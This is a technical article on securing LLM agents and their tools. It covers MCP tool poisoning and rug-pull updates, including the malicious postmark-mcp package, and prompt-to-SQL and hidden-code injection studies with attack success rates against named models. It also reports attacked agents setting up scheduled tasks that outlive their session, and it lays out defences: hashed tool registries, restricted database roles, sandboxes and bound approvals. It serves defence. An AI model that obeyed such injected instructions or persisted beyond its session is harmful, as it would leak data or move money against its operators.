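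None of the 12 frameworks checked descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios. Smolagents, in which the model writes code instead of ordinary tool calls, had the highest rate, 34.4 per cent.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four organisations, and all four declined to treat it as a flaw in their software. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software kit pointed to review of tool calls by the application that contains the agent. In practice, the company that deploys the agent has to do the checking.

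Obvious tool poisoning seems rare in the public registry. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found none, which puts the true rate of obvious poisoning below about 0.03 per cent. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions.

A tool's description can also steer the model without any hidden instruction. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested small edits to descriptions, such as assertive wording, a claim that developers actively maintain the tool, or an example of its use. Combined edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than ten times as often, according to the summary in *Advertising to Agents* (2026). A vendor that wants more business has an incentive to write this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language.

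A system that lets anyone add a tool remains vulnerable even if better models may become less sensitive to the wording of tool descriptions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on agents that use tools registered by web pages. Against three recent models, attacks through the wording of descriptions had average success rates between 0 and 59 per cent, depending on the attack. Two attacks that exploited the registration mechanism succeeded in 94 and 100 per cent of cases.

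### How quickly a review goes out of date

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or address. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change left every identifier the same, so a user who checked only the names would have missed it. 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the harness can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

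The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to the tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked the tools and found that by the latest version, 32.5 per cent of the initial ones had changed and another 22.1 per cent were no longer there.

Most of these changes are probably improvements, but they can still widen what an agent can do. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined 228 pairs of successive releases from official and popular servers. In 20 pairs, the update added or widened a potentially sensitive argument but kept every old call valid, so developers would normally regard it as safe.

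An update can also change what the same call does. A request to create a repository that specified only its name produced a public repository in version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server, but a private one in version 1.4.0. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that during an ordinary update or rollback, a model could rely on the private default in the newer definition while its call reaches a machine still running the older version, which would publish the code.

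### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, an update to a mail tool began copying users' messages to an outsider. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. On 15 September, someone with no connection to Postmark published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). Koi Security, which discovered the email theft, explains that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's real project of the same name.

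The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that made the publisher a hidden recipient of every email. These emails could include invoices and password-reset links. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reported 1,500 downloads a week, which doesn't measure how many companies sent mail through the package. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September.

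Postmark's *Security Alert* describes the publisher as building trust over 15 versions. That sounds like a long record, but it took two days.

Suppose the invoice agent had used this package to send payment confirmations to suppliers. Comparing tool definitions would probably not have caught the change, because the extra line was in the code that sends the mail. A filter on outgoing network traffic would probably have missed it too, because the copies went out through Postmark's own service as ordinary email.

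Simpler controls would have worked. Checking with Postmark would have shown that it had not published the package. Fixing the version at 1.0.15 would have avoided the later release, whereas a configuration that names no version may fetch the latest one when the server next starts. Waiting two weeks before installing new releases would also have been enough, although this rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

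### Comparing a tool with its approved definition

A company starts with an approved registry, its own list of the tools its agents may use. In OpenAI's guide, each entry gives the tool's owner, its expected effect and the deployments that may use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want the list to include tool versions, and want companies to check regularly that those versions are still secure.

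A gateway then shows each agent only its approved tools. GitHub's setup for its agentic workflows does this, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The gateway also has to check the calls, because a model might read the name of an unlisted tool somewhere else and request it.

To detect changes, the registry stores a hash of each approved definition. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different string. The gateway sorts the fields and removes extra spaces before computing the hash, so that formatting differences don't change it.

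Suppose that the accounting vendor runs the server that offers `pay_invoice`. One morning, the definition contains a new line, marked here with a plus sign:

```diff
  {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "description": "Pay a recorded invoice.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
+       "payee_iban":     { "type": "string" },
        "invoice_record": { "type": "string" }
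      },
      "required": ["invoice_record"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
```

The gateway handles it as follows:

1. It requests the tool list and computes a hash over the name, description and schema of each tool.
2. It compares each hash with the one in the registry. The hash for `get_purchase_order` matches, so the agent can use that tool as before.
3. The hash for `pay_invoice` does not match. The gateway withholds the tool and sends its owner the old and new definitions with the difference marked.
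4. The owner approves the new definition, in which case the registry stores its hash, or rejects it.

This update would have passed a compatibility test, because `payee_iban` is optional and every old call still works. But the server used to take the bank account from the company's records, and now the model can supply one it read in a supplier's PDF. The reviewer can see this from a single line.

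The company could keep paying invoices during the review if the gateway enforced the old schema and rejected any call with the new field. That would be reasonable for a tool that only looks up orders, but it is risky for payments because the vendor may also have changed what the old call does, as happened with GitHub's repositories. OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the right owner has reviewed them. The company could apply this strictly to tools that change data or send it out, and let read-only tools through after a quicker check.

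The comparison has to happen every time the gateway fetches the list. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions from the protocol in July, so the protocol no longer defines a session start at which to check. The hash should also cover the tool's read-only and destructive labels, since a changed label can switch off a confirmation prompt. The registry should also store the server's address and require approval if the server moves to another host.

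Automatic scanning can help the reviewer but can't replace the review. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It flagged 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that had a good reason to mention another tool.

### What signatures and hashes miss

A publisher can also sign its tool definitions cryptographically, which lets the gateway check who published a definition and whether anyone altered it in transit. MCP itself relies on encrypted connections and does not verify the integrity of messages, so the NSA suggests signing them. Checking a tool's signature would expose an impostor if the company already knew Postmark's real key. A valid signature would not show that the tool was safe, since the publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every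 version with their own key.

A signature or hash of a tool's definition doesn't cover the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. A company that runs the server itself can close most of this gap by pinning the exact versions of the package and all its dependencies, and storing hashes of those files.

When a tool runs on a remote server, the company can see the tool's definition but not its code. The vendor, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, can change the code at any time without changing the definition, so the definition's hash will still match.

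The company can test a remote tool's behaviour by sending it known requests and comparing the answers with earlier ones. *ProbeID* (2026) uses this method, and in its rug-pull test the share of corrupted calls fell from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. Some tools are hard to test this way because their answers change for legitimate reasons. Over 77 days, seven tools' answers drifted even though the recorded versions of their servers never changed. A malicious server could also recognise the test requests and answer them correctly. Nobody should test a payment tool with real money, so the vendor would have to provide a test environment that runs the same code.

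The company may therefore prefer to run its own copy of a server for sensitive work, as the NSA advises for private data. If it must use a remote server, the payment limits in the accounting application still apply, whatever the server's code does.

Regular reviews are still necessary. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry for 89 days and found that focusing on entries that had changed before would miss others that had gone out of date. It recommends tying each review to the exact content the reviewer saw and checking the whole registry periodically.

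### Searching an approved catalogue

Discovery lets an agent find the right tool without a developer connecting it in advance, and these controls might seem to defeat that purpose. Discovery also makes tool search possible, in which the harness avoids much of the overhead of a large catalogue by loading only the definitions relevant to the current task.

The company can keep most of these benefits by letting the agent search only tools that someone has approved. Suppose the finance department's catalogue contains 200 tools, and an agent that answers suppliers' questions starts with just one, `search_tools`. A supplier asks about a missing credit note:

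1. The model calls `search_tools` with "find a credit note".
2. The gateway searches the approved catalogue and removes any tool that this agent or its current user may not use.
3. It returns the stored definitions of the two or three best matches, and the harness adds them to the context.
4. The model calls one of them. The gateway checks that the live definition still matches the approved hash and forwards the call.

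The model receives the stored definition, so changes the vendor later makes to the description don't enter its context. The company can also replace the vendor's sales language with a plain description, so that a tool isn't selected in a search because of persuasive wording. These measures protect only the choice of tool, because the tool's results still come from the live server and may contain instructions.

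The catalogue can grow without changes to the agent. Once a reviewer approves a new tool, the next search can find it. Providers often reuse their processing of an unchanged prompt, and adding tool definitions during a task can prevent that. A harness can avoid some of the repeated processing by adding new definitions at the end of the context and leaving the earlier ones in the same order.

The agent can no longer use tools that nobody has reviewed. When a search of the catalogue finds nothing, the agent should refer the task to a person, and the gateway can log the failed search so that the catalogue's owner knows which tools to review next.

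## Model output passed to databases, shells and payments

An approved tool whose definition has not changed can still receive a harmful argument. Whenever the invoice agent calls a tool, other software acts on text the model wrote. A database may run a query, an operating system may start a program, or a bank may send money. Because an attack or a mistake can corrupt that text, the software should trust it no more than text a stranger typed into a web form.

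Security engineers use the term "improper output handling" when an application passes a model's output to other components without enough validation. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which defines the term this way, advises developers to treat the model like any other user.

The harm that model output can do depends on where it goes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, the model usually lets an outsider influence a component that trusts whatever it receives, and seldom creates the underlying weakness itself. They built a test application whose agent could fetch any web address and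 attacked it in five ways with seven different models. Success rates varied widely between models, although the flaw in the application was always the same. Most remedies for such flaws predate language models.

### Values in a fixed query

When the invoice agent looks up an order, the developers can write the database query in advance and leave a gap for the order number:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT item, amount_due FROM orders WHERE order_number = %s",
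    [order_number],
)
```

In this parameterised query, `%s` is a placeholder, and the value that fills it is a bound parameter. If text in a PDF causes the model to supply a fragment of SQL as the order number, the database searches for an order whose number matches that text and finds none.

Bound parameters are enough to prevent SQL injection here, but they do not ensure that the value is correct. The model may supply the number of another supplier's order, so the server still has to check that the order matches the invoice. Parameters also cannot supply table or column names. If the model can choose how to sort a list, the server should map its choice to one of a few column names that the developers wrote.

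### Queries that the model writes

Fixed queries do not suit an assistant that has to answer questions nobody foresaw. Suppose a department manager asks the company's new reporting assistant which suppliers have raised their prices most this year. The model writes a complete SQL statement and the harness runs it.

Parameterised queries do not help when the model writes the whole statement, because the untrusted part is the command itself. A statement that deletes a table is destructive even if its values are handled safely. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, lists them together with read-only execution and output validation. Only read-only execution and output validation restrict what a statement written entirely by the model can do.

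*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this problem, which it named prompt-to-SQL injection. The researchers built a mock job site with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a library for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database account could run any statement on any table. They tested seven attacks, including deleting a table, changing another user's record and planting text in a job advert that altered the chatbot's answers to other people. They ran each attack 30 times and, where possible, tested it on both a version of the chatbot that made one query per question and a version that could make several.

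All the attacks succeeded in every run, with one exception. Against the version that could make several queries, the altered answers appeared in only 60 per cent of runs. Adding rules to the prompt against changing data or reading other users' records did not stop the attacks. The researchers had picked these seven attacks as representative examples, so the result does not mean that every attempt would have worked. It does show that rules in the prompt could not protect the database when the account had full permissions.

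Models newer than GPT-3.5 still have this problem. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents that analyse data by writing SQL or Python. They prepared 350 attacks, 25 for each of 14 techniques, and ran 3,075 tests. One technique hides SQL in a database field, where the model may copy it into its next query. Another hides Python code or shell commands in the same way. The table shows how often each succeeded against DB-GPT, an open-source agent, with four different models.

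| Model | Hidden SQL | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% |

Each figure comes from only 25 tests, so the gap between 24 and 48 per cent is six tests. The researchers also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single response. The table therefore does not show which model is safest, but it also does not support the idea that changing the model solves the problem.

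In the study's tests of two commercial services, 24 per cent of the hidden SQL attacks succeeded against Google's BigQuery agent and none succeeded against the Databricks agent. The Databricks agent often cited its policy when it refused, and Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should keep such instructions in the context throughout a session. But Databricks also limits its agent's access with a separate permission system, so the instructions may not be the only reason the attacks failed.

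Models often break access rules stated in their prompts, even without an attacker. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines 3,160 questions about 53 databases with realistic job roles to create 21,502 test cases. The prompt lists the only columns and operations each role may use. In one example, a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee, but the obvious query needs a table of employees that the analyst may not read.

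Many models that scored well without access rules did much worse with them, especially open-weight models. Some applied the rules correctly in their reasoning but then wrote a prohibited query. Additional training and worked examples in the prompt helped little. Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should continue to enforce access rules itself.

### Limits that the database enforces

The strongest control is a database role, meaning an account inside the database, that has very few rights. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could set up the reporting assistant like this:

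```sql
CREATE VIEW reporting.invoices AS
  SELECT invoice_number, supplier_name, department, amount_eur, paid_on
  FROM accounting.invoices;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO reporting_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.invoices TO reporting_agent;
```

A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. This one leaves out the suppliers' bank accounts. The role `reporting_agent` can read the view but has no rights to the table behind it. If the model writes a query for bank details, or one that deletes invoices, the database rejects it regardless of what the prompt or a malicious note contained.

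**Row-level security.** A view like this still shows every department's invoices. Row-level security can restrict each manager to her own department, but only if the database can identify the user. Wang and colleagues note that many agents connect through one shared account, so the database can't distinguish between users. The harness should pass on the user's identity, ideally by connecting under a database role for that user. Some applications store the user's name in a session setting that the row-level rules read. This is risky when the model writes the SQL, because the SQL may be able to change the setting.

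Views can also bypass row rules by accident. By default, PostgreSQL reads the table behind a view with the rights of the view's owner. If the owner is an administrator whose account is exempt from the row rules, as the agent's account was in the Supabase demonstration, the view returns every row. The administrator can avoid this by writing the department condition into the view or by giving the view an owner who is subject to the rules.

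Row rules may also make a correct query return a misleading answer. If a manager asks for the company's total spending, the database may silently add up only her department's invoices. The assistant should state which departments a figure covers.

**Parsing.** Before a query reaches the database, a gateway can parse it, which means breaking it into its grammatical parts, and reject anything outside an approved subset of SQL. For the reporting assistant, the subset might be a single `SELECT` statement that uses only views in `reporting` and a short list of functions, such as sums and averages. Fei and colleagues express the rule for data access precisely. Let P(q) be the set of permissions that a query q needs, each one a combination of table, column and operation, and let Π be the set that the user's role has. The query is acceptable if

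P(q) ⊆ Π

They used a parser to apply this test when building their benchmark, and a gateway could do the same before running a query. The gateway can also give the model a clearer reason for a refusal than a database error would, so that the model can try a permitted query or report to the user that it cannot answer. But a parser may misread unusual syntax or not support a particular database's latest features, so it works best alongside the restricted role.

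A permitted query can still bring the database to a halt. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an agent called LAMBDA paired every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA could not cancel a running query, and eight of its tests ran past the 30-minute limit.

A time limit would have helped, but a cap on the number of rows returned might not have, since a query can work through trillions of pairs and return one total. PostgreSQL has a setting for time limits, but a session can change its own limit, so the harness should also be able to cancel the query from outside.

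A row cap helps against bulk exports but does little against someone who combines several small answers. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, which has only one taxpayer. The difference between the two totals is that person's tax. Likewise, an analyst who is allowed to see hourly wages and hours worked can calculate salaries without access to the salary column. The company can refuse totals that cover only a few people, but comparing the totals for two large, overlapping groups can still reveal the total for a small one. To catch that, the gateway would have to track what a user has already learned.

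### Word filters and "read-only" labels

A filter that blocks any query containing `DELETE` or `DROP` takes less work than a parser, but it cannot distinguish a command from a value, so it would reject a search for invoices from a supplier of drop cloths. It also misses harmful statements that use other words, such as a `SELECT` that calls a stored function that changes data. Attackers can also disguise a blocked word by changing its formatting or characters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider wording-only filters fragile.

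Whether a "read-only" label prevents writes depends on how it is enforced. The label is only a request to the model when it appears in a prompt, and only a hint to the harness when it appears in an MCP tool definition. Some servers open a read-only transaction, a group of statements that the database handles as one unit, before they run the model's output. If the server accepts several statements at once, one of them may end the transaction and allow the next to write. A database role without write permission prevents this, but it can still expose whatever it can read, so the reporting assistant also needs the restricted view.

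Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences: narrowing database permissions, rewriting queries automatically, asking a second model to check for attacks, and loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance. Preloading removes the need for a query, so it suits a chatbot that answers questions about one customer's account, but it would be impractical for five years of invoices. A second model may catch some attacks that a word filter misses, but the attacker's text can mislead that model too.

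### Shell commands

The invoice agent has to extract text from PDFs, and a small program called `pdftotext` can do this. A developer could run it in either of these ways:

```python
# A shell interprets the whole line, including the file name
subprocess.run("pdftotext " + file_name + " -", shell=True)

# The program receives the path as a single argument, without a shell
path = f"/srv/invoices/{email_id}.pdf"
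subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/pdftotext", path, "-"], timeout=20)
```

A shell is the program that interprets commands typed into a terminal. Certain characters have a special meaning in the shell, such as marking the start of another command. In the upper version, a file name containing these characters can make the shell run a command the developer didn't intend. This is called command injection, and it is the shell equivalent of SQL injection.

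In the lower version, the developer has chosen the program in advance, and the operating system passes it the path as one piece of data. The model supplies only the email's number. The server checks that the number has the right format, a letter and six digits, and builds the path itself.

Some programs are unsafe even when their arguments are passed as a list. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. Here the path always begins with a slash, so the model cannot turn it into an option. The list provides no protection if the fixed program is a shell or a Python interpreter and the model supplies the code as an argument.

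Commands can also run where developers do not expect them, such as in a web page template. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed a model's reply to Jinja2, a Python library that fills in such templates. The application used the reply as the template itself, so Jinja2 evaluated expressions in it, and an attacker could use one to run commands on the server. As with SQL, the solution is for the developer to write the template and pass in the model's reply only as a value.

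Such flaws occur in published software. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite Snyk Labs, a security research group that demonstrated command injection in an MCP server. They also cite LLMSmith, a study that traced paths from user input through a model to functions that execute code. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known security flaws. These figures do not show what share of frameworks or MCP servers are vulnerable.

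### Sandboxes for code that nobody can fix in advance

Data analysis agents often need to write new programs, so a fixed list of commands would make them useless. Their code should run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that SQL needs less sandboxing than Python, because SQL is a more specialised language and databases have their own access rights. Python code can normally do whatever the account that runs it can do, including opening files and contacting other computers.

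Wang and colleagues ran 150 attacks on each of four open-source agents, trying to make them do something unauthorised, and recorded how far the attacks spread. One of the agents, DB-GPT, runs generated code in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox. Seventeen of the attacks on DB-GPT affected the container, but none reached the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. On each of the other three agents, between 4 and 14 attacks reached at least one of these. Some set up scheduled tasks that would keep carrying out the attacker's instructions after the session ended.

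These agents differed in more than their sandboxes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the container. The result is still consistent with what a container is supposed to do, since the 17 attacks succeeded against DB-GPT and the container only limited how far they spread.

A sandbox does not protect the data the company puts into it. If the code inside has a full copy of the supplier list and an open internet connection, it can send the list out without escaping the sandbox. The sandbox for invoice analysis should therefore receive only the records it needs, have no network access and hold no credentials. The company should also delete it after each task, so that a scheduled job or altered file left behind by one task cannot affect the next.

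Another option, described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is to keep the results of a database query away from the model that writes the code. The reporting assistant could write a query and a charting program from the manager's question and a description of the tables. The harness would run both and show the chart directly to the manager. An instruction hidden in an invoice would then never reach the model, though the manager's own request could still contain one, for instance in text she pasted from an email. The drawback is that the assistant could not comment on the chart or notice that a figure looked odd.

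### Payments that match the schema and are still wrong

A payment call contains no query or command to inject into, but the payment can be wrong even when every argument has the right type and format.

In the original version of `pay_invoice`, the model fills in the amount. The PDF of invoice 7718 shows €4,800, but the model swaps two digits and requests €8,400. The schema accepts any positive number up to 25,000, so the call is valid. The supplier and the order exist. Marta Weiss may pay up to €10,000, so her limit does not stop the payment either. The company overpays by €3,600.

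In the narrower set of tools, `record_invoice` compares the model's figure with the amount due, which the server calculates. Suppose order 3302 covers two deliveries of paper worth €4,800 each, and only one has arrived. If the server only checked that the invoice did not exceed the order's total of €9,600, it would accept the misread figure of €8,400. It should instead calculate the amount due as the value of the goods delivered minus the invoices already recorded. That gives €4,800, so the server rejects the invoice for €8,400.

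Once the agent has recorded the invoice correctly, the payment proceeds as follows:

1. The model calls `pay_invoice` with the number of the stored invoice and nothing else.
2. The server locks the invoice record so that no other run can pay it at the same moment. It reads the amount and the supplier from the record, and the bank account from the supplier's file.
3. It checks €4,800 against Weiss's limit and against what remains of the day's total. If the payment exceeds either, it goes to a person for approval.
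4. The server creates an identifier for the payment, such as `PAY-7718-1`, and saves the payment under it as "pending".
5. It sends the payment and the identifier to the bank.
6. When the bank confirms the payment, the server marks the invoice as paid.

The identifier in step 4 is an idempotency key, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

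Suppose the bank sends the €4,800, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and calls `pay_invoice` again. The server finds the pending payment and sends the bank the same key, `PAY-7718-1`. The bank recognises the key and returns the original result without moving any more money. A server that checked only whether the invoice was marked as paid would pay a second time, because the invoice is not yet marked.

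This works only if several details are right:

- The server creates the key, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt.
- The bank rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount or account.
- The server creates a second key, `PAY-7718-2`, only after the bank has confirmed that the first payment failed. A timeout is not confirmation.
- Pending payments count towards the daily total. Otherwise, two runs that start together could both use the last €5,000.

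Banks and payment services may also delete keys after a while. If the agent retries days later, or if the bank does not support keys, the server should look up the earlier payment before it sends anything.

An idempotency key identifies one intended payment, so it will not catch an invoice that enters the system twice. If the model records the same invoice as "7718" and later as "07718", the server will create two records with different keys. Checking the invoice against the order can catch this, because nothing remains due after the first invoice.

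These steps still let through a false invoice that matches a real delivery, and they rely on the bank account in the supplier's file being correct.

### Tenth on OWASP's list

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications in August, eight months after its separate list for agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that improper output handling ranks tenth. It ranked fifth in the 2025 edition.

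Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP's project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The incident count does not reflect how much damage each incident did, and the ranking does not show how close tenth place was to ninth.

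Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of other risks and sees no sign that this one has diminished. The entry now also covers terminals that act on control codes in a model's output, and applications that automatically load outside content the output refers to, which can leak data.

Incident counts are hard to interpret. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list, but by incidents alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but it could equally explain a low count for any other well-known risk, including unsafe SQL.

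The categories also overlap. If a hidden note leads a model to write a query that deletes a table, the cause is partly prompt injection, partly excessive rights and partly improper output handling. Counting the incident under only one of these understates the others. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry, *CWE-1426*, for improper validation of AI output, but discourages its use for labelling real vulnerabilities. A flaw in a real product is therefore more likely to appear under an older heading, such as SQL injection or command injection.

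OWASP might classify the misread amount on invoice 7718 as misinformation rather than improper output handling. Misinformation is seventh on the list and now covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions. Practitioners ranked this risk near the bottom in their vote, but it came near the top in the incident records.

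## Approvals that do not fix the exact action

When a payment needs a person's approval, the approval offers little protection unless the action she saw, the action she authorised and the action that ran are all the same. Suppose the invoice agent prepares the payment for invoice 7718 overnight, and in the morning Marta Weiss sees "€4,800 to the paper supplier" on her screen and clicks "Approve". If the agent wrote that line, or if the click releases whatever payment is pending at that moment, the bank may receive a different payment from the one she saw.

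### The precedent in European payment rules

Banks already had this problem with their own customers. In the European Union, someone who pays online usually has to confirm the payment with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, which together produce an authentication code. A stolen or reused code would be dangerous if it worked for any payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore sets these conditions:

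- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.
- The bank accepts the code only once.
- The bank protects the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

Dynamic linking is the regulation's term for the link between the code and the payment. A code issued for a €4,800 payment to the paper supplier cannot authorise a payment of €48,000, or a payment of €4,800 to someone else.

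A company can also confirm many payments at once, but the code must then be specific to the total and the payees. According to *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, an answer from the European Banking Authority, changing, adding or deleting a single account number invalidates the code for the whole batch. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover how the total is divided among the payees, so a company that borrows the idea for its own approvals should fix each amount as well.

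The rule doesn't specify how to calculate the code. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows the code to include only part of the payee's account number, or none of it, as long as a change of payee still invalidates the code.

These rules apply between a bank and its customer, so they don't govern Weiss's approval inside the accounting application. Banks may skip the procedure for a dedicated corporate payment channel if regulators are satisfied that the channel is equally secure. It is also unsettled how the rules apply when an agent starts the payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank is then authenticating the customer or the authority she delegated. The EU is working on a successor regulation, and the Council adopted its position on 29 October. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, reads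 that text to mean that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make cannot avoid strong authentication by counting as a merchant-initiated payment.

### What agents' approvals leave open

Approvals for agents often lack one or more of these conditions.

| What Weiss approves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The tool `pay_invoice`, for the rest of the session | The agent makes further payments that she never sees |
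| A summary that the agent wrote | The summary omits or misstates a detail |
| A request that other software can still edit | The payment that runs differs from the one she read |
| A payment, with no record of whether the approval has been used | A retry or a later request uses the approval again |

These failures can happen without an attacker. A model may summarise a payment carelessly, or "correct" an argument after Weiss has approved the payment. A harness that restarts after a crash may repeat a step she had already approved. Asking her for a one-time code wouldn't help, because an ordinary code shows that she was present but not what she agreed to.

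In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) looked for such weaknesses in ten agent runtimes, the software libraries and platforms developers use to build a harness. They tested nine and examined the code of the tenth. The tests used a stand-in for the model so that the results would not depend on the model's choices. One of the nine runtimes tested had no approval feature.

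Researchers could test in eight runtimes whether an approval was tied to the exact action. Three passed, and a fourth passed unless someone could write to its session database. In the other four, the arguments could change after the approval, and the runtime would execute the new ones. In five runtimes, restoring an earlier saved state let an approved action run twice. The researchers could test seven runtimes for limits on floods of approval requests. None had such limits, and in five of them a single model turn produced 20 pending requests.

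The audit covers developers' default approval features, and a careful team can close several of the gaps itself. Kodathala and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. They found one published weakness in a later release than the original report had listed, so a company should test the version it has installed.

An approval can also fail because the question is too vague. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through the harness. In one test, the user saw the same question for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both went ahead after the user accepted. MCP's specification already directs developers to a different mode for sensitive requests.

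### Tying the approval to one payment

Effect binding applies the banks' idea to any tool call. It starts with an effect descriptor, a fixed and complete record of what the call would do. In the narrow design, the model calls `pay_invoice` with only the number of a stored invoice, so the gateway must look up the amount and the bank account before it requests approval. If Weiss approved only an invoice number, the bank account on that invoice could change before the payment ran.

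For invoice 7718, the descriptor might look like this:

```json
{
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "agent": "spiffe://example.com/agent/invoice",
  "amount_cents": 480000,
  "approver": "marta.weiss",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T09:10:00Z",
  "invoice": "7718",
  "payee": "S-2041",
  "payment_id": "PAY-7718-1",
  "tool": "pay_invoice"
}
```

Much as it does with tool definitions, the gateway first puts the descriptor into a canonical form, so that differences in formatting, such as 4800 or 4800.00, don't change the hash. RFC 8785 defines such a form for JSON. With Δ for the descriptor, the approval then proceeds as follows:

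1. The gateway computes h = SHA-256(canonical(Δ)). SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result.
2. It stores Δ and returns only a reference number to the agent.
3. It generates an approval card from Δ and sends it to Weiss's phone by a route that the agent cannot alter. The card shows the supplier, the full account number, the amount, the invoice and the expiry time.
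4. Weiss approves with her fingerprint. Her phone signs a message that commits to h, the reference number and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
5. The gateway checks the signature with her public key.
6. It checks that the approval is unexpired and unused, marks it as used in the same operation, and executes the stored Δ. If the agent sends the arguments again and they produce a different hash, the gateway refuses the call.

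Suppose that the last digit of the account number changes after Weiss has approved:

```text
Approved:  "account":"DE89370400440532013000"   hash h
Changed:   "account":"DE89370400440532013001"   hash h′, and h′ ≠ h
```

Her phone signed h, so the signature does not cover the changed payment and she would have to approve it separately. A bank would probably reject this account number anyway, because European account numbers contain check digits that catch a single wrong digit. Check digits do not catch a switch to another person's valid account, but the hash changes in both cases.

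The single-use rule has to account for the payment's idempotency key, `PAY-7718-1`. A retry under the same key needs no new approval, because it is still the payment Weiss approved. A new attempt under `PAY-7718-2` needs a new approval because it has a different descriptor.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, called ASU, and tested it with scripted attacks that altered or reused an action after approval. Four such attacks succeeded in every trial when the approval covered only the session, but none succeeded against ASU.

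They also proved the design's main properties with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The proof that a person approved the action that ran depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the card, an outsider cannot register the first signing key in that person's name, and the approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign. The last is needed because the phone signs the message without displaying it. Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed.

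### Who writes what the approver sees

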